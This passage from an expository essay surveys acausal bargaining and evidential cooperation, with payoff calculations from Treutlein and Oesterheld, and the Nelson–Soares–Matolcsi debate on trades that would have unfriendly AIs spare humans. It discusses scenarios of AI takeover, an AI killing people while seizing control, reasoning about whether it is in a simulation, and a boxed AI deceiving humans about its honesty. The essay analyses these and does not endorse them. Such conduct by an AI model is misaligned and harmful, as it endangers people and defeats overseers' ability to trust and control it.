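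When n is large, the first term hardly matters, because what the player gives up in its own universe is tiny compared with what happens in all the others. The main loss from cooperating is that all the other players who share its values, and whose choices are correlated with its own, also give something up. Cooperating is worthwhile if the other types provide enough to outweigh that loss.

Whether there is a deal can therefore depend on the number of players. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types. A player who defects provides 3 for its own type and nothing for the other, while a player who cooperates provides 2 for both. With only two players, each can expect 4 if everyone cooperates and 4.5 if everyone defects. Defecting is better because each player knows its own type, but the other player has only an even chance of being the other type and therefore a trading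 partner. With eleven players, each can expect 22 if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone defects. In general, each of n players can expect 2n from cooperation and 1.5n + 1.5 from defection, so cooperation is better when there are more than three players.

This depends on many players sharing the same type. If nearly every player had different values, n − 1 times the probability of any given type would stay small no matter how many players there were, and Treutlein says it is unclear what would happen then. He also assumes that all players start with the same prior and that their beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type. Agents in different universes may not start with the same prior, and he thinks dropping this assumption could shrink the gains or invalidate the whole analysis.

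### How quickly the gains disappear

An agent's existence is evidence that its type is common, so players tend to think their own type more common than others think it is. Treutlein calculates how much this disagreement reduces the gains from trade when there are two types in symmetric positions and a very large number of players. Let p now be the probability that a player assigns to any other player being of the other type. If p is 1/2, both types agree on how common each type is. If p is 0, each player thinks everyone shares its values, so it sees nobody to trade with.

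Suppose each player has one unit of resources, and that spending x on a type's goals in one universe adds √x to that type's payoff. If everyone spends a share s on the other type's goals, a player can expect

(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s

from each of the other players. This is highest when s = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where it equals √((1 − p)² + p²). Without a deal, the player can expect 1 − p. As a proportion of that, its gain is

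√(1 + (p/(1 − p))²) − 1.

The gain is about 41 per cent when p is 1/2, 5 per cent when p is 1/4 and 0.6 per cent when p is 1/10. For small p it is roughly p²/2, so Armstrong's double decrease appears here too.

This result depends on payoffs rising with the square root of spending. If they rise with the logarithm instead, so that every doubling of what a player spends on a goal adds the same amount, the best share to spend on the other type's goals is p. If p is so small that this share is less than one unit of resources, there is no trade. The table shows the gains when each player has 100 units of resources and when it has a billion.

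| p | Share given away, square root | Gain, square root | Share given away, logarithmic | Gain, logarithmic, 100 units | Gain, logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

When p falls from 1/2 to 1/10, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 67 with square-root returns, but by a factor of 10 with logarithmic returns and a billion units. A player with that many units can give away a tenth of them and lose little value, while the other type gets most of what it could want. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which reaching some deal matters far more than who gets the larger share.

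The percentages need some caution because they depend on where one puts zero on the payoff scale, which Treutlein sets at one unit of spending for logarithmic returns. The shares given away don't depend on that choice, and they too fall much more slowly with logarithmic returns. How badly uncertainty hurts acausal bargaining therefore depends on what the agents value. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values its billionth paperclip as much as its first, so it has neither kind of returns.

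Some players won't cooperate whatever the agent does, because they follow CDT or reason differently. Treutlein therefore splits each type into players whose decisions are linked with the agent's and players whose decisions aren't, and counts only the linked ones. If n is large, linked players can be rare without affecting the result, provided they are equally rare in every type, because the losses and the gains shrink together. But suppose that the two types are equally common, and that each player thinks it is linked with one in ten players of its own type and only one in fifty of the other. Among linked players, its own type then outnumbers the other by five to one, which has the same effect as lowering p from 1/2 to 1/6. With square-root returns, the gain falls from 41 per cent to 2 per cent of what the linked players would have provided without a deal.

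### Helping agents who can't help in return

Under ECL, as Oesterheld proposed it, an agent should act on such estimates without looking for a particular partner. He starts from a version of Hofstadter's game in which each of twenty players can add either $2 to every other player's payoff or $5 to their own. Each player knows that the others think about such problems in the same way. Each gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect. Oesterheld then replaces the players with agents across a very large universe, some of whom will presumably think about the problem in the same way, and replaces the money with whatever those agents value.

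He recommends that an agent in this position pursue a weighted sum of the values of everyone who reasons as it does. The agents linked with it will then do the same in their own universes. In his simplest calculation, n agents are perfectly linked. Each can produce a benefit b for its own values or a benefit c for each of k agents chosen at random from the n. If they all choose to help others, there are nk acts of help shared among n agents, so each can expect to receive k of them. Helping is better if

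kc > b.

The result no longer depends on the number of agents, and it gives no priority to the agent's own values. The number of defectors doesn't matter either, since they would have defected anyway. Oesterheld calls the assumptions behind this result unrealistic, particularly the perfect symmetry.

In this scheme, the agents that receive help need not be the ones that give it. Oesterheld illustrates this with six people in a circle. Each can give $5 to the next person or keep $2, so nobody can repay the person who helped them. If the game were repeated, they could still enforce cooperation by punishing defection, but the punishment would have to pass around the whole circle to reach the defector, and one careless player would interrupt it. Players who rely on a link between their decisions don't have this problem. Each should give if doing so makes it more than 40 percentage points more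 likely that the person before her gives, regardless of the circle's size.

Cooperation can work even in a line, where each player can help only the next one. Suppose the players don't know their positions and all decide alike. The first player can give but receives nothing. Even with only two players, each has a 50% chance of being second, so each expects $2.50 on average if both give and $2 if both keep.

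Cooperation can fail when players know their positions in the line. The first player sees that nobody can help her, so she defects. The second works this out and defects too, as does every later player by the same reasoning. Updateless players would keep giving. Oesterheld suggests that players in the middle who aren't updateless may do better not to think about the start of the line.

Agents in different universes could easily be in such a line because some can know more than others. Oesterheld imagines that some universes have very simple laws of physics and others have complicated ones. People in a complicated universe may naturally suppose that many universes exist, since that could be a simpler theory than one that singles out their own laws. People in a simple universe have no such reason, and may never consider that anyone lives elsewhere. They might still cooperate with one another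 because their decisions are linked. Oesterheld thinks people in the complicated universes should help them anyway. Doing so makes it more likely that agents who know about the complicated universes, but whom the people there can't identify, will help in turn.

This makes acausal bargaining considerably easier. The friendly AI no longer has to find an AI that wants paperclips, has derived the friendly AI's existence and will respond to its choice. The agents it helps can be of a different kind from the agents that help it. The problem of unusual agents also becomes less serious, because agents elsewhere can promote values without knowing who holds them. An AI with a very strange history can still benefit if many other agents want what it wants, but if its values are strange too, hardly any agents will think of promoting them.

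Oesterheld says an agent can leave out those who don't cooperate in this way at all. Everyone who does cooperate knows that this rule won't affect them, so they lose nothing by adopting it. He advises against anything stricter, because an agent that looks for rules that favour it over other cooperators has to expect that agents who reason like it are doing the same, and some of their rules would exclude it.

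### What an agent still has to estimate

An agent that doesn't need to identify a partner still has to estimate how values are distributed among agents elsewhere and how much it would have to give up to serve each set of values. It also has to estimate, for each set, what share of those agents make decisions linked with its own. As in the example with one in ten and one in fifty, the ratios between these shares matter most, and proponents of ECL disagree about those ratios.

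Other agents' values are also hard to estimate, and some people object that we could never be sure enough of them to spend resources on them. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth care about many different things, so whatever a person values, other values are probably about as common. Someone who grew up on a planet where everyone had the same values might have grounds to ignore other values. Oesterheld adds that an agent can cooperate without knowing what other agents want, by making sure its successors will cooperate once they find out. His example of such a successor is a future superintelligent AI, which should understand distant agents much better than we do.

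This answers the part of the objection about how common different values are. But an agent also has to know what would satisfy those values, and it is likely to know this better for its own. The friendly AI knows in great detail what its makers want, but may have only a rough idea of what some distant species would count as a benefit. Suppose an attempt to help the other type succeeds only with probability g. In the square-root example, this has the same effect as multiplying p/(1 − p) by g. If the two types are equally common, the gain falls from 41 per cent to 12 per cent when g is 1/2, and to 3 per cent when g is 1/4. Leaving the job to a better-informed successor avoids much of this loss, which makes it the stronger of Oesterheld's two replies.

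*ECL potential objections and FAQ* discusses the objection that even a small chance of acausal influence could dominate an agent's decision. An agent might be 90 per cent confident that it has no such influence, but the remaining 10 per cent covers effects in an enormous number of universes, and nobody knows whether those effects are good or bad. In the paper's example, the expected value of an act could lie anywhere between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰. Choosing a single figure doesn't help much, because any small piece of evidence that tips the estimate one way is also multiplied across all those universes. The objection is most serious for acts that could either help or harm other agents' values, and weaker for an act that nearly everyone concerned would welcome, if the agent can find one.

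### Subgroups that would rather leave

Even with good estimates, an agent may question whether to include everyone in a deal. Bargaining models usually assume that the parties either all agree or get nothing, but in ECL, some agents could cooperate only among themselves. Treutlein calls a deal stable if no group of agents could all do better by leaving it. The set of stable deals is called the core.

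The Nash bargaining solution isn't always in the core. In Treutlein's example, three players can each provide 3 for themselves. Each of the first two can instead provide 2.5 for both of them, or 2 for all three. The third can provide at most 0.5 for each of the others. Without a deal, everyone gets 3. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the player who contributes least gains most. The first two can get 5 each by leaving the third out, in which case the third gets 3.

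Whether a stable deal exists depends on what the other players would do if a group left. With additive payoffs, at least one stable deal always exists if a group considering leaving expects the others to make the efficient deals that are worst for it. Treutlein's suggested no-deal payoff makes this assumption. In this example, one stable deal gives the first two players 5 each and the third 3.

If a group instead expects outsiders to keep pursuing their own goals separately, there may be no stable deal. That happens in Treutlein's earlier example, in which the third player loses when the other two cooperate. The first two won't accept less than the 8 each they can get by cooperating with each other, and the third won't accept less than the 15 it expects if everyone acts separately, but no deal can give all three that much.

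Treutlein considers instability a serious problem for ECL because an agent would then have to work out which group to join as well as which deal to choose. Agents in different universes can't negotiate to form a group, so a group could only consist of agents who separately reach the same conclusion about whom to leave out. Each would also need to be confident that the others hadn't left it out. Joining such a group therefore takes more knowledge than joining a deal with everyone.

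Ignorance can therefore keep agents in a deal that includes everyone. Suppose the three players in the first example all make the same decision before they know which of them is the weak one, and each cares equally about its payoff in all three positions. The Nash solution, which includes everyone, is then worth 4.78 on average, while the deal that excludes the weak player is worth only 4.33, so they all prefer the Nash solution. Once they learn their positions, the two strong players do better by leaving that deal, unless they are updateless.

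## A disputed case: friendly and unfriendly AIs in different branches of history

If history keeps splitting into branches, humanity may build a friendly AI in some of them, while in others an unfriendly AI takes over and pursues goals nobody intended, such as making paperclips. The friendly AI could make some paperclips in its own branch, and in return the unfriendly AI could spare the humans in its branch. People have argued about this trade for nearly twenty years, partly because we might be in a branch where an unfriendly AI takes over.

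### From deterrence to trade

The idea goes back to a proposal Nelson (2007) made on a mailing list and his blog. He imagined an unfriendly AI, built in 2040, whose only goal is to carry out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It would turn the Earth into computers to do this. People in 2007 couldn't stop it, but they could publicly promise that if humanity built a friendly AI instead, they would ask it to create a copy of the unfriendly AI and show the copy everything the original would have seen. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, they would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it made itself friendly, they would let it finish. The unfriendly AI could read about this promise and couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

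Nelson worked out the payoffs in a puzzle where Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI, and a coin toss decides which of them does. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build an AI that cares only about its own reward. Nobody can tell in advance which of them is competent. Controlling the whole world is worth 1 to Bob's AI, and leaving people reasonably free is worth 0.999. Alice announces that if she wins the toss, her AI will run Bob's AI in a simulation and cut off its reward unless it leaves people free. If Bob's AI assigns probability s to being in that simulation, seizing everything is worth 1 − s to it, so it should leave people free if s is above 0.001.

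In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that the philosopher Adam Elga had already discussed a similar threat against a human villain, Dr Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil would let himself be deterred, but wasn't entirely comfortable with that conclusion. Nelson suspects that Elga himself would not give in.

Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but was worth trying. The AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its goal might concern only what happens outside them. His later list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), adds that humans might have no real chance of building a friendly AI, or might not bother to run the simulation afterwards.

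Another objection was that an unfriendly AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Alice's threat would then have no effect on the simulated AI. This is a commitment race, and Alice could try to win it by resolving to punish the AI anyway. Others on the mailing list avoided the race by turning the proposal into a trade, in which friendly and unfriendly AIs simulate one another and each gives the other something it wants.

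### What it would cost to spare humans

The price of this trade depends on how common friendly branches are. In the many-worlds interpretation, each branch has a weight that plays the part of a probability. Let r be the total weight of the friendly branches divided by that of the unfriendly ones. If sparing humans costs an unfriendly AI a share c of its universe, and the friendly AI pays a share y of its own, the unfriendly AI gains if

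ry > c.

This assumes that the unfriendly AI wants as many paperclips as possible and cares about paperclips in each branch only in proportion to that branch's weight.

Soares thinks r may be extremely small. He points out that giving humanity a 20 per cent chance of success is different from thinking that it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches. Someone can think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the light-speed limit can be broken without thinking that one photon in every billion breaks it. We may be unsure whether humanity is up to the task, even though the answer is the same in almost every branch that starts from the present.

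He gives the example of a doomed world that would have needed 75 even-odds quantum coincidences to succeed, which makes r 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². He puts a star system at roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, and says that the survivors would struggle to buy even one for the losers with all their matter. On these rough figures, they could buy one with about 4 per cent of their matter, but if the doomed world had needed five more coincidences, all of it would not be enough.

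The main reply is that an AI may have to give up very little to spare humans. One participant complained that Soares's essay spends much of its length on whether an AI would give up half the universe, when the real question is whether it would give up something between a millionth and a trillionth. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks the AI might lose most from delay, because an AI in a hurry to colonise space might want to turn the whole Earth into a factory first. Each year, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes permanently unreachable. Allowing for rival aliens who might get there first, Matolcsi estimates that an AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million by waiting a year.

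This table shows the smallest share of its universe that the friendly AI would have to pay.

| Relative weight of friendly branches | To cover a year's delay | To cover one star system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻²³ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²¹ |
| 1 in a billion | More than it has | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | More than it has | 4% |

The friendly AI has to give up little of its universe if friendly branches are merely uncommon. The trade becomes impossible if they are so rare that even its whole universe isn't enough to offer in return, and Matolcsi accepts that the trade would be difficult at one in a billion. He also accepts that an AI might kill a great many people while still fighting for control, since it would lose far more by losing that fight than any trade could make up for.

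A commenter on Nelson's proposal suggested that the AI might instead place little value on small fractions of the available resources. It would then hardly mind giving up one planet, but it would also have little interest in receiving ten in return.

The deal must also be worthwhile for the friendly AI. If the value humans get from resources is proportional to the amount they use, giving up ten planets to save one is a bad trade. Soares suspects that one big universe full of good things is more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make the trade even worse. Matolcsi replies that many people would gladly give up a few planets to keep other humans alive, and he promises to give up planets from his own share. A commenter objects that nothing would bind the people who later had to keep this promise, and compares it to a child's vow to spend all his adult income on comic books. Matolcsi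 answers that a child who had solemnly vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of his money that way would usually keep his word. Another commenter thinks that an AI would still accept the deal if it saw even odds of receiving the promised planets.

### Paying for goals that nobody can identify

Soares also objects that unfriendly AIs could have many different goals. He suggests that 1 per cent of branches might survive, 1 per cent make paperclips, 1 per cent make giant gold obelisks, and so on. The friendly AI would have to divide what it offers among all these goals.

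Dividing resources among several goals doesn't by itself increase the total a friendly AI must give up, provided that it divides them in proportion to how common each goal is. Suppose 1 per cent of branches have friendly AIs and the other 99 per cent have AIs that make paperclips. Each friendly AI must then devote to paperclips at least 99 times the resources that one unfriendly AI gives up by sparing its humans. If the unfriendly branches are instead split equally among 99 goals, each goal receives one ninety-ninth of those resources, but the AIs with that goal also spare humans in one ninety-ninth as many branches.

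The problem is more serious if the friendly AI doesn't know which goals other AIs have. Suppose it considers a million goals equally plausible, but only a thousand of them belong to AIs that exist in some branch. If it divides resources equally among all million, 99.9 per cent goes to goals that no existing AI has. An unfriendly AI that knew it was real would therefore want the friendly AI to give up a thousand times as much in total as it would if the friendly AI knew which goals existing AIs had.

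Soares compared the real histories to thin, wiggly curves drawn on a disk. It is easy to choose a plausible point on the disk, but hard to choose one that lies on a curve. He guessed that even after enormous effort, the friendly AIs might be left with 50 bits of uncertainty, or possibly 1,000. Each bit doubles the resources they must offer, so 50 bits would multiply the amount by about 10¹⁵. If friendly branches were one in a billion, that would be enough to prevent them from obtaining even one star in trade.

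### An offer made through simulations

Matolcsi proposes a way to make the offer without finding a particular unfriendly AI. The friendly AI simulates many civilisations that are about to build AI. When an unfriendly AI takes over in one of them, the friendly AI offers it a bargain. If it commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone, it gets ten planets in the friendly AI's universe. It must commit before it can find out whether it is in a simulation. If it refuses, the friendly AI stops it, but may let it keep running on a server.

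An AI that takes over in a real branch faces the same choice. If it spares its humans, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If it assigns probability s to being in a simulation, it should accept when 10s is greater than 1 − s, that is, when s is above 1/11. If there is only an even chance that the friendly side will keep its word, s must be above 1/6. The friendly AI can make acceptance more likely by offering more planets or running more simulations.

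Matolcsi would offer different terms to an AI that mainly wanted to survive. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that served humans, have a 50 per cent chance if it only spared them, and have at most a 25 per cent chance if it did neither. He wants every simulated AI to end up glad it was created, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the arrangement doesn't count as a threat. Nelson's proposal, by contrast, relied on punishment as well as reward.

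The simulations reduce the need to identify the counterpart. The friendly AI doesn't have to predict whether a simulated AI will accept the deal, because it can watch what that AI does and reward it afterwards if it does accept. It can also find out what that AI wants. But the humans it hopes to save are in other branches, and the AIs there resemble the simulated ones only if the friendly AI has chosen its simulations well.

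In the example of a million goals, an AI that doesn't yet know whether it is real can consider the average result for all of them. Every goal receives a millionth of what the friendly side gives, but only one goal in a thousand belongs to a real AI that has to give something up. On average, AIs gain as long as the friendly side gives more in total than the real AIs lose, so the factor of a thousand disappears if an AI can't tell whether it is real.

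Soares eventually accepted this point while he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet on their disagreement. He withdrew his argument that the friendly side must pick out the real AIs. He agreed that the trade could work if the goals of simulated and real AIs didn't differ in any way an AI could predict, and if an AI couldn't discover which kind it was. He still expected a superintelligence to be very hard to fool about this.

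The friendly AI can therefore bargain with a population without identifying a particular member. The unfriendly AI doesn't need to identify the friendly one, but it must estimate how many civilisations make such offers and what they want in return. Soares asks why the unfriendly AI should expect a simulator to reward kindness to humans, rather than success at its own goals or a universe full of corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the descendants of a successful humanity have an obvious reason to simulate this period. He published his proposal partly as evidence for future AIs that people like us would make the offer. This gives an AI more reason to expect the human offer, but it would still have to weigh that offer against those from other simulators it could imagine.

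Soares and Matolcsi also disagreed about whether the simulations are necessary. Soares thinks the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that counts what happens in every branch, because a million simulated AIs that receive ten planets each are worth the same to it as one that receives ten million. Matolcsi agrees, but thinks the first unfriendly AI might follow something more like CDT. A CDT agent would refuse a purely acausal trade, but it could accept this offer because, if it is in a simulation, sparing the humans causes the friendly AI to reward it.

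An unfriendly AI could make a counter-offer in the same way. After taking over, it could simulate its younger self and reward it for ignoring humans. If it wins in nearly every branch, it can run far more simulations than the friendly side. Matolcsi answers that the rewards would take more resources than the simulations, and that people who badly want Earth saved would offer more than an AI that values each planet equally. The commenter who raised the problem doubted that simulations could give humans a larger share than their chance of winning justifies. That seems right for an AI that takes every branch into account. Simulations may lead more kinds of AI to accept the deal, but they don't give the friendly side more resources to offer.

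An unfriendly AI in another branch might compete with friendly civilisations by offering two of its planets for one, and its branch might have more weight than theirs. Soares also thinks the most likely buyers are aliens in the same universe, who could meet the AI and trade with it for the humans or for stored scans of their brains, without any acausal reasoning. Matolcsi still wants the simulations, because they could protect humans even where no friendly aliens are within reach.

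### Dealing with the nearest branches first

One suggestion is that the AIs that took control in recently separated branches should deal with each other first. Two branches that split a year ago share almost all their history, so the friendly AI in one can work out in detail which people and programs produced the unfriendly AI in the other, and vice versa. Each therefore knows almost exactly whom it is bargaining with. If the branches split two centuries ago, different people built the AIs, and each AI knows little more about the other than what civilisations of that sort tend to build. The AIs could settle the most predictable deals first, then use their remaining resources to bargain with more distant branches.

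A doomed branch, however, may have hardly any nearby branches with friendly AIs. Soares describes a trade-off between how recently branches split from ours and how many of them survived. People in a branch that split off recently would care most about saving us, but if our failure was nearly inevitable, almost all such branches failed too. Branches that split off long ago may include more survivors, but their people have far more doomed civilisations to save and know less about each one.

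Suppose that recent friendly branches have a relative weight of 1 in 1,000, and that half of the resources they give go to goals that unfriendly AIs really have. Older friendly branches have a relative weight of 1 in 10, but only a ten-thousandth of what they give goes to such goals. A contribution of the same size is then worth 50 times as much to the unfriendly AIs if it comes from the recent branches, so it makes sense to start with those branches. If the recent branches' weight were only one in a billion, the older branches would be much better partners. The simulation offer would also favour older branches, since it reduces the need to know exactly which AIs exist.

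Matolcsi and another participant argued that Soares's figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ was far too low. Suppose Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in ten billion. A single quantum event before his birth could have led to another person as useful as him, so one such event can change the chance of success by at least that much. An event ten years ago that gave him one more week of work might change it by one in ten trillion. Both numbers are far larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. They said that if quantum events made less difference than that, Soares would do better to work on malaria than on AI safety.

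Soares agreed that 75 coincidences could very likely save a world if they began fifty years earlier, since different people would be born. He was much less sure that coincidences in the last few years could do so. He added that he meant worlds that are in fact doomed, and that his work is worthwhile because of the worlds where success is still possible. This distinction answers much of the objection, because the calculation averages over both kinds of world. An AI that has already won may be able to tell which kind it is in, and if its victory was nearly inevitable, it has little to gain from the branches closest to its own.

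Matolcsi thinks the AI should then consider every civilisation roughly like ours, including those that separated from ours two hundred years ago. He also argues that if we decide to hand over resources when we win, our decision is evidence that people in other branches will do the same. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for rescuers from a distant civilisation, but not for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions could be much more closely linked with ours. The recently separated branches may therefore be the easiest to predict and to influence, even if they have the fewest resources to offer.

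### When one of the parties is human

All these trades are between AIs, or between an AI and a civilisation with AIs to help it. The friendly side bargains for the safety of the humans in the unfriendly branch. People often confuse this with a bargain in which humans today build or release an AI and expect something from it in return. Most of Soares's essay is about that second bargain.

The bargain fails, as in Soares's example of the AI in a box, because the humans who let the AI out are only guessing that it is honest. An honest AI would want to show them its honesty, but a dishonest one could make all the same arguments. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its program that humans can't follow, and cooperates only with those who understand it well enough to find the password. Alien superintelligences can still trade with this AI, but the humans get nothing.

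Humans might hope to get at least a star system, on the grounds that they surely have more than one chance in 10²⁴ of judging an AI correctly. Soares replies that the AI can look back at what humans did and, if they looked in the wrong place, become almost certain that they did. A probability of 10⁻²⁴ is only about as unlikely as 80 coin tosses all landing heads.

Humans would also have to state what they wanted precisely enough to bind the AI, and another developer's AI might offer to take over for a smaller share of the universe. Soares argues that anybody able to overcome these problems wouldn't need the bargain. They could keep the AI switched off unless it designed a new AI that they could verify would spend 0.1 per cent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans value. If it refused, they could try another AI. This makes the second bargain nearly useless, but it doesn't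 affect the first, because a friendly superintelligence might understand an unfriendly one far better than any human could.

In the discussion of Soares's 2022 essay, Dai suggested that Yudkowsky had once held a view like the one Soares was attacking. Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever said advanced agents would be friendly to one another, rather than good at coordinating with each other but not with us. Dai then quoted an old comment about a game with public and private rounds, in which only smart players can work out which rounds are private. Yudkowsky had argued that the smart players should cooperate even in private rounds, because the other players would predict any failure to do so. Dai thought this implied that humans who couldn't build a friendly AI should cooperate by building an unfriendly one, which should then cooperate by treating them well.

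Another participant answered that this would follow only if humans refused to build any AI that wouldn't treat them well. At present they have no way to make their choice depend on how the AI would treat them, so it can treat them like the rock marked "cooperate". He doubted that this was a prisoner's dilemma at all. Dai objected that the prisoner's dilemma was designed so that neither player could respond to the other's move. Yudkowsky's innovation was to suggest that the players might still make their choices depend on each other through simulation or logical inference.

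Yudkowsky explained that by a less clever player he had meant one that couldn't tell which rounds were private but could otherwise simulate the smart players faithfully. He hadn't realised they were talking about humans, and he apologised for the possible misunderstanding. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had discussed how Dai himself was predicting a smart player in the same thread, and that the article they were discussing mentioned humans in its first paragraph.

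Dai seems to be right that the old discussion included humans. But Yudkowsky had warned him in it that a person who predicts a TDT agent incorrectly will lose out, because the person's choice then doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Yudkowsky's earlier view therefore implied that humans could bargain with an unfriendly AI only if they could predict it correctly. Dai remembered him as too optimistic about whether they could, and neither of them claimed in the later exchange that humans can do it now.
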